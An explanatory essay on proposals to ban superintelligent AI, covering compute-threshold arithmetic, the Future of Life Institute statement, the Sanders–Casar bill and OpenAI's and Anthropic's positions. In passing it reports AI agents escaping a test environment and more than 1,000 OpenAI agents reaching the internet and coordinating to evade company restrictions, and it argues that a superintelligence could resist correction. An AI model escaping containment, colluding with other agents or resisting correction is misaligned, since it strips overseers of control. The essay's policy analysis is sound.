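# AI companies that aim at superintelligence and the proposal to prohibit it

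## What superintelligence means and what a limit aimed only at it would forbid

Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Several leading AI companies say they want to build one, and a large group of scientists and public figures wants the law to forbid it.

The definition comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 in which about 71,000 signatories ask for a prohibition. The companies are open about their ambition. Microsoft has set up a "MAI Superintelligence Team" and Meta has renamed its AI research arm to stress the same goal, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief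 executive, said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years.

One way to enforce a prohibition is to limit the computation used to train a model. If governments agreed on a limit high enough to permit everything short of superintelligence, the companies' present products would stay legal, but building superintelligence, their stated goal, would be illegal.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, though companies' definitions differ. OpenAI defines it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. This definition concerns jobs, so a system could meet it and still do worse than the best human specialists, or than ordinary people at tasks nobody pays for. When OpenAI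 released its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its own leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia talked openly of AGI arriving. A limit aimed only at superintelligence would therefore have to distinguish it from systems already on sale that some people consider AGI.

The strict definition of superintelligence leans on its small words: "significantly", "all humans", "essentially all". A machine that beats every living person at proofs and programming does not qualify if people still beat it across some wide range of other mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set the bar in much the same place, at AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". But the Future of Life Institute's own press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, has only "most cognitive tasks", and drops "significantly".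 A machine could pass the looser test and fail the stricter one, and whoever built it would be inside the law under one wording and outside it under the other. (None of these senses matches "Super Intelligence", since 29 September 2026 the US executive branch's official name for AI of every kind.)

### Counting the arithmetic

Today's AI models consist of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model often has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It doesn't depend on speed, so a small cluster of chips running for a year can perform the same number of operations as a large one running for a week.

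Treaty drafters like total compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) calls total compute a key determinant of what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) more modestly calls computing resources "an available proxy".

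The usual estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out afterwards how to change each parameter costs about four more. Now take a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion tokens of training text (2 × 10¹³):

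6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is a realistic size for 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that one family of those models had perhaps 450 billion parameters active on each token and 60 training tokens for every active parameter. The same formula, which counts only the parameters a model uses on each token, then gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10²⁶.

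A hypothetical ceiling of 10²⁵ would forbid the trillion-parameter run, which is twelve times that size. To comply, the developer would have to cut both the parameters and the training text to less than a third of their size. A hypothetical ceiling of 10²⁸ would permit the run, which uses 1.2 per cent of that allowance. The developer could make both the model and its training text nine times larger and still comply.

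Nobody knows which of the two ceilings would stop superintelligence, because nobody knows how many operations would mark it, or whether any single figure would. If 10²⁷ operations are enough, the higher ceiling would not prevent it. If superintelligence needs 10³⁰, the same ceiling would eventually forbid many harmless products.

Published proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposed international agreements, four of which set a hard ceiling on training compute: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from different aims and appetites for risk, but it would surely be narrower if there were an agreed estimate of where the danger starts.

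Proposals also use the figure of 10²⁵ operations for different kinds of threshold. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues makes it a hard ceiling. The two schemes with a ceiling of 10²⁷ require a developer to have a licence above 10²⁵. Anthropic has suggested since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models should begin at 10²⁵, so that the rules cover more models, including its own. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be illegal under Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, would need a licence under the two schemes, and would bring regulatory duties under Anthropic's suggestion.

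Any compute threshold would also have to come down over time to keep covering the same dangers, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less arithmetic. Nesov guessed that the training methods that became available in 2026 cut the arithmetic needed by a factor of about three. Suppose, for illustration, that such a gain came every year. A result that takes 10²⁸ operations today would then take only 10²⁶ in a little over four years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes some disagreement among experts over whether thresholds should count only the first, largest stage of training or also later refinement and the computing a model uses when it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,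 2026) weighs it as a basis for limits.

### Four restrictions that people confuse

Talk of "stopping AI" covers at least four different measures, and they fall on a company's business in very different ways.

| Measure | What a company could still sell | What it would have to abandon | The run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General pause | The models it already has | Every more capable model, for as long as the pause lasts | Illegal until the pause ends, if it would advance the frontier |
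| Low compute cap | Its existing models and small new ones | All large new models, including successors to today's products | Illegal |
| Superintelligence-only limit | Everything short of superintelligence, new products included | Superintelligence | Legal |
| Rule that slows development | Everything, some of it later | Its present speed | Legal, perhaps after a wait |

The boundary between a pause and a cap is the least clear. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button", which would work through control of the chip supply, licences, or hardware settings that keep a large cluster from running without authorisation. Their pause sets a numerical limit, as a cap does, but a pause holds the frontier roughly where it is for a time, while a cap can be set well below the frontier and stay there. OpenAI briefly imposed a pause on itself in September 2026, when it stopped training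 and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Scher and colleagues make the clearest proposal for a low cap. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The trillion-parameter run would use 120 times the permitted amount. People could keep using older models, partly because many developers have already published theirs for download and no treaty could recall the copies. But nobody could modify an old model using more than 10²³ further operations. Monitoring would start at 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which they think is more than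 a hobbyist would reach by accident. They would also restrict research into better algorithms. A company could keep its current models, but it would have to give up most of its future ones and close part of its laboratory.

No well-known proposal limits only superintelligence. The closest are the two schemes with a ceiling of 10²⁷, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the other by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The trillion-parameter run would use about an eighth of what that ceiling allows. But both schemes also require licences from 10²⁵ upwards, and Aguirre, judging by the title of his essay, wants to "close the gates" to AGI as well as to superintelligence. Both are therefore broader than a limit aimed only at superintelligence. One of the better statements of the narrow approach came from OpenAI. In a 2023 post about controlling superintelligence, Altman and his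 colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). They were arguing for oversight, not a ban, but they and the prohibitionists could have agreed on how to treat lesser AI.

Rules that slow development are usually called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AI above a given level of capability appears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants slower capability gains so that work on the risks can keep up, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress "will still seem fast".

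Larsen and Dean (2026) give the most concrete version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their worked example, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. A company under such a rule might well sell more than before. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid run-up in which AI systems improve AI, by about a year.

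OpenAI's latest proposal also belongs with the slowing rules, despite its repeated use of the word "limits", because it assumes that somebody will build superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They do not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

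### Where the conflict lies

Two firms might sell the same products: coding agents, research assistants and translation tools, all at about the level of a good professional. The first firm wants to keep selling these tools and make them cheaper and more reliable. The second has announced that they are steps towards superintelligence.

For the first firm, a limit aimed only at superintelligence is the mildest of the four restrictions because it forbids nothing the firm meant to make. A pause would block next year's model, and a low cap would block nearly every model after that. Even a slowing rule would leave fewer chips for the firm's next product.

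The order is different for the second firm. A pause or a slowing rule only delays its goal. A low cap is still the worst outcome, because it rules out the firm's products as well as its goal. But the superintelligence-only limit, which has little effect on the first firm, forbids the second firm's declared purpose, however slowly and carefully it is willing to proceed.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The second firm could therefore still hope that the prohibition will be lifted, though it could not meet either condition on its own.

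The other complication, which affects both firms, is that the limit is mild only while there is a wide gap between the computing needed for human-level tools and for superintelligence. If better algorithms brought superintelligence within reach of 10²⁶ operations, any ceiling low enough to stop it would also stop the trillion-parameter run, and the superintelligence-only limit would become a low cap. backslashN read Anthropic's disclosure as really bad news for agreements that rely on compute. Nesov answered that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. That seems right, but nobody has measured the gap.

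The companies and the supporters of a prohibition disagree about whether people could keep a superintelligence under control, and whether anyone has the right to try before the public agrees. They also dispute how much of the investment in AI is a bet on superintelligence and how much would remain if companies built only tools, and whether a treaty could define what it forbids in terms an inspector could check. Another dispute is whether competition from rivals rules out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in remarks that Axios quoted, and company leaders say something similar about one another. Finally, the two sides disagree about whether companies resist a prohibition because it would outlaw their declared goal or for the same reasons that businesses resist most regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator,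 leans towards the second answer. He told his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

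## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The best-known demand for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. In one sentence, it asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". A short preamble says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists the signatories' concerns about superintelligence, which range from people losing their economic role, freedom and control over events to possible human extinction.

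The prohibition would end only if there were both a scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for it. If every AI researcher came to believe it was safe but most voters still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how much public support counts as strong. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal is more restrictive than he suggests, because it requires public support as well as safety, and because without a procedure for establishing scientific consensus, the prohibition could easily last for decades.

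The signatories agree on little else. They include Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noted that five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time had signed, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. At one point the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

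The institute's announcement named no head of a leading AI company among the signatories. In 2023, however, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had all signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

The institute released a national US poll with the statement. In the poll, 73 per cent of Americans wanted robust regulation of AI, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the Future of Life Institute's fuller summary describes as "fast, unregulated development". The press release gives neither the number of people polled nor the exact questions. The wording matters because people are less likely to support a technology if the question suggests that it might be unsafe.

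Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll doesn't show that. People who want light regulation, slower progress or have no opinion could all decline to endorse fast, unregulated development, and they would all be counted in Tegmark's 95 per cent. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence because it is about superintelligence. Even a sceptic about the wording would struggle to find strong public buy-in in that result.

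### The argument and the objections to it

Supporters of the statement broadly argue that governments should prohibit superintelligence but not less capable AI. They note that leading companies say they are building superintelligence, although nobody can yet show that people could control it. If control failed, they argue, nobody could undo the harm. They also argue that less capable systems can provide most of what people want from AI.

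AI companies have published evidence that they want to build superintelligence. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wang thinks the hardest part of building machines smarter than people is probably already done. He also finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Within hours of the post, lawmakers in Washington were quoting him in support of a ban.

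Companies may be exaggerating their plans to build superintelligence, since a grand goal attracts investors and recruits. Prohibitionists can answer that a ban would take nothing away from companies that are exaggerating, and would serve a purpose if any are serious. This argument holds only if the law covers nothing short of superintelligence. If it also covers ordinary products, companies that were only exaggerating could lose something too.

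The claim about control rests partly on recent accidents. In his office's announcement of his bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, US Senator Bernie Sanders says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Supporters of a ban argue that a company that can lose track of systems less capable than its own engineers should not build one that is more capable than all of them. In a speech reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a supporter of a British bill went further, saying that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a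 rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

One could object that these accidents are weaker evidence than they seem. None of the systems was a superintelligence, the companies did find the failures, and poor containment in 2026 doesn't mean that good containment is impossible. It is also somewhat odd to ask scientists to agree on the safety of a machine that nobody is allowed to build.

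Prohibitionists reply that developers should bear the burden of proof. Russell argues that requiring adequate safety measures is not asking much, since the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who wrote the bill with Sanders, told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A ban limited to superintelligence would also leave every weaker system available for safety research.

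That research could satisfy the statement only if methods that control weaker systems also work on stronger ones. In that case, scientists could reach a consensus while the ban was in force, and governments could lift it. But if controlling a machine cleverer than its overseers is a different kind of problem, testing weaker models would not settle the question, and the ban would be permanent in practice. Some prohibitionists expect this. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, wrote in the subtitle of an essay that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

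One argument for prohibition is that superintelligence could cause irreversible harm. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contends that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* begins from that claim but doesn't depend on it. It argues that even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent, a figure it attributes to other leading experts, governments should postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

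Nobody has measured that 10 per cent, and postponement has victims too if superintelligence would have cured their diseases. Some rough arithmetic helps here. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that waiting would remove the risk of extinction completely. Then

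800 million ÷ 60 million per year ≈ 13 years.

On these assumptions, a delay of up to 13 years would save more people alive today than would die because of it. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the limit drops to about 16 months. So someone who is very optimistic about superintelligence, and who counts only people alive today, could believe the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and still reject a ban lasting decades.

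Most prohibitionists would also count every later generation that extinction would prevent from existing, and if those lives matter at all, they far outweigh the 800 million. Governments can repeal a ban that turns out to be a mistake, but extinction is permanent. People might not get a chance to correct a superintelligence that went wrong gradually either, because a machine that outperforms everyone at essentially everything would presumably be better at resisting correction than people would be at imposing it.

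One answer to the worry that a prohibition would delay cures is that people could have most of them without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute wants "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education, and beyond". Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders who signed, wants such tools quickly and calls smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary".

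On the day Sanders announced his bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection doesn't apply to the statement, which calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence and would allow advances below that level. A better objection is that the benefits may be hard to separate from the prohibited level. AI companies mostly build large general models and sell them for every purpose, and improvements in one generation show up across many uses. Nobody knows how much of the benefit could be gained without reaching superintelligence.

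In his essay, Wang took the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had resisted mathematicians for 167 years, as the clearest sign that superintelligence is coming. A prohibitionist can conclude from the same proof that AI short of superintelligence already solves the most famous problems in mathematics, so there is no need to go further. Both readings seem fair, and the second is at least a strong reason to doubt that a ban on superintelligence would halt science.

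The premises support a ban limited to superintelligence only if the law can distinguish superintelligence from less capable systems and a ban in one country does not simply move the work to another. The evidence also fits this remedy awkwardly, because every accident on Sanders' list involved a system that such a ban would permit. Anyone who finds those accidents alarming has a reason to restrict today's frontier models as well. Some prohibitionists do want to go further than the statement. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a plan in Chapter 8 for preventing even AGI.

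### Stated goals as evidence

Andrea Miotti, who helped write one of the two treaty schemes with a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, also writes for ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators in several countries to ban superintelligence. His article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in *TIME* on 23 September 2026, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Much of his argument is that there have already been warnings and the companies have carried on.

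People who argue against waiting need some reason to think that the companies won't stop by themselves, and one reason is the companies' declared goals. Regulators usually have to guess where an industry is heading. A chemical firm doesn't announce that it intends to pollute a river, and if it does pollute one, it can say that it never meant to. The AI companies, by contrast, have said that they are trying to build superintelligence, which is what campaigners want to forbid. That is why the Future of Life Institute put the companies' "stated goal" in the preamble of its statement, before any of the dangers.

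Campaigners use the companies' safety promises in a similar way. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post by Bilge and Miotti (2026), starts with OpenAI's admission in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. The post then cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers. Sanders' office quotes three older promises. Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without safeguards they did not have. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its protections did not keep pace with them. The senator's office says that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

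That last charge needed revising within weeks, because OpenAI paused later in September. The company soon resumed, but it made both decisions itself, which is roughly what the campaigners complain about. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* had already cited industry leaders who sounded more open to slowing down. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause or a slowdown if others joined in.

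AI companies' declared goals make it hard for them to claim that a ban on superintelligence targets an imaginary project. These goals are much weaker evidence of whether or when the project will succeed, since people announce goals that they never reach. Some proposals don't require evidence of intent. For example, an inspector who enforces a ceiling on training compute only has to count operations, and a run of 10²⁸ breaks a ceiling of 10²⁷ whatever its owner intended. The declared goals matter most in persuading a legislature to pass a law.

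### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had been drawing on the statement for months. In March 2026 he drafted a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, and its findings quote the statement's central demand (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). On 3 September he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, the day Miotti's article appeared.

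The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This would have included AGI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill itself covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs elsewhere.

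Dropping "match" brings the bill's definition closer to the statement's, but the bill might well still cover a system that beat an ordinary person at most tasks and lost to specialists at many of them, which the statement's definition excludes. The bill is also stricter because its ban is permanent unless Congress repeals it, with no provision for lifting it if scientists and the public change their minds.

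The bill's ban on superintelligence has no compute threshold, but its separate, temporary pause on "advanced" AI covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. The trillion-parameter run would exceed that threshold, so a developer could not begin it until the pause ended. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

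The department would have a seat in the Cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders' office compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes as a court action that would force the company to dissolve and stop doing business for good.

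The most contentious part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait, defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have.

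This objection is serious, and it rests on the bill's text and its sponsors' words. A defender could say that the bill should stop models that speed up AI research, because they bring superintelligence closer. That may be right, but it is an argument for restricting present systems, and it gives up the promise that companies can keep everything short of superintelligence. Even a company that sold only professional-level coding agents, and didn't want to build anything more capable, would be in legal trouble under this bill.

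*Reason* also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness in law usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a company meant to build something forbidden. The executives' public warnings could count against them more than their ambitions, because the warnings suggest they knew of the risk.

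Some of the companies' staff support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable AI deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants "a more measured approach". The companies' reactions depended partly on whether they thought a pause at home should wait for an international agreement.

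The Senate version is now S. 5493. It has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a narrower successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The new bill would need careful drafting, because the present one uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

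In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

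## Why OpenAI and Anthropic want limits or delays but not a prohibition

Like the campaigners, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have written that people could lose control of very capable AI, that no company can manage this risk alone, and that some public authority should be able to hold a developer back. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid developing superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied, but the two companies want to keep working on it, under limits or with delays, while safety research catches up.

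### OpenAI's aim since 2023

Most of OpenAI's position comes from its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked regulators to leave less capable AI alone. They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

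For such systems they wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find these projects. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The three men also suggested that the leading developers might join a single project set up by governments, or agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year.

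The nuclear comparison doesn't really support OpenAI's position. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to have nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors help enforce that prohibition by checking that nobody diverts civilian material into bombs. OpenAI's inspectors would instead supervise companies while they built the dangerous technology itself. A closer copy of the nuclear arrangement would permit useful AI and forbid superintelligence, which is roughly what the campaigners want.

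Altman and his colleagues gave two reasons for building superintelligence anyway. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and the technology is already heading toward it. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

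These points explain why stopping would be difficult, but not why it would be risky. Presumably the risk is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would not. The difficulty also affects OpenAI's own proposal. To find every project above a threshold, inspectors would have to monitor chips and electricity around the world, just as an authority enforcing a ban at that threshold would, so a secret laboratory that could evade a ban could also evade inspection. OpenAI could answer that fewer laboratories would hide from inspectors who let them continue than from police who shut them down. That is probably true, but it makes a ban harder to enforce than an inspection scheme, but not impossible.

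In 2025 Altman wrote about the goal more openly. In his January essay *Reflections*, he said that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He added that the company loved its current products but was "here for the glorious future". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he wrote that OpenAI was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". He suggested first solving the alignment problem, meaning how to make AI systems reliably do what people want in the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

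After those two essays nobody can reasonably describe superintelligence as a by-product of OpenAI's commercial work. Altman put it ahead of the products himself.

He was more guarded by April 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives OpenAI's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and mentions superintelligence mainly as a source of power. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence and the power that comes with it, or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second, and in June OpenAI repeated that a future with widely spread power is safer. A third possibility is that nobody has a superintelligence, and a ban that worked would also keep a handful of companies from controlling one. Altman's worry about concentrated power is therefore a reason to share superintelligence only if somebody is going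 to build it.

In the same document, Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety or social problems "before proceeding further". He seems willing, then, to stop for a while. He also defends iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing each new level of AI so that society can adapt to it. As an example, he cites GPT-2, an early language model that the company was nervous about releasing, and he now calls that worry misplaced.

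Iterative deployment works when a mistake is small enough to learn from. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, and if OpenAI had misjudged it, the company could have dealt with the consequences. The campaigners' main fear is that no one could recover from the first serious mistake with superintelligence, so a run of harmless releases is little evidence that the method would work for superintelligence.

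OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes the goal less cheerfully in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in "the sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

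Two weeks after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI listed its priorities in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The first is to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working on alignment with its help, and finding ways for people to stay part of "the self-improvement loop". OpenAI therefore intends to build the system that makes recursive self-improvement possible, and hopes to use it to make the process safe. This could work if the automated researcher is as good at alignment as it is at making models more capable. If it is better at making models more capable, the safety problem grows faster than the solution, and people would have to hold back the most productive researcher they had ever had.

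### Two principles and a pledge

OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, is its most cautious statement so far. Altman and Brockman still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which they say speeds up science, finds treatments and strengthens defence against cyberattacks. But OpenAI now gives the same reason for continuing to build and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes, which is its belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control.

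Their first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second, in OpenAI's wording, is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds" should require showing that "sufficient safeguards are in place". A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers a duty or a halt. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They would set the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what the models do.

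*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for the first principle, which is more radical than the principle itself. They write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A system could pursue people's goals and still not be under their control if they couldn't overrule it, just as a child is not in charge of a wise and caring guardian. On this view, solving the alignment problem would not be enough, although in 2025 Altman had treated it as the step before giving everyone superintelligence.

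Many prohibitionists would agree with all of that. In their statement, they ask for superintelligence to be controllable as well as safe, and Aguirre makes much the same point when he warns that superintelligent agents would absorb power. But they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet, while OpenAI concludes that developers should build it up to a limit.

In a pledge that Constantin quotes from the post, Altman and Brockman also say they would give up superintelligence altogether if building it "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". They think every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Keeping the pledge might require OpenAI to abandon its main goal.

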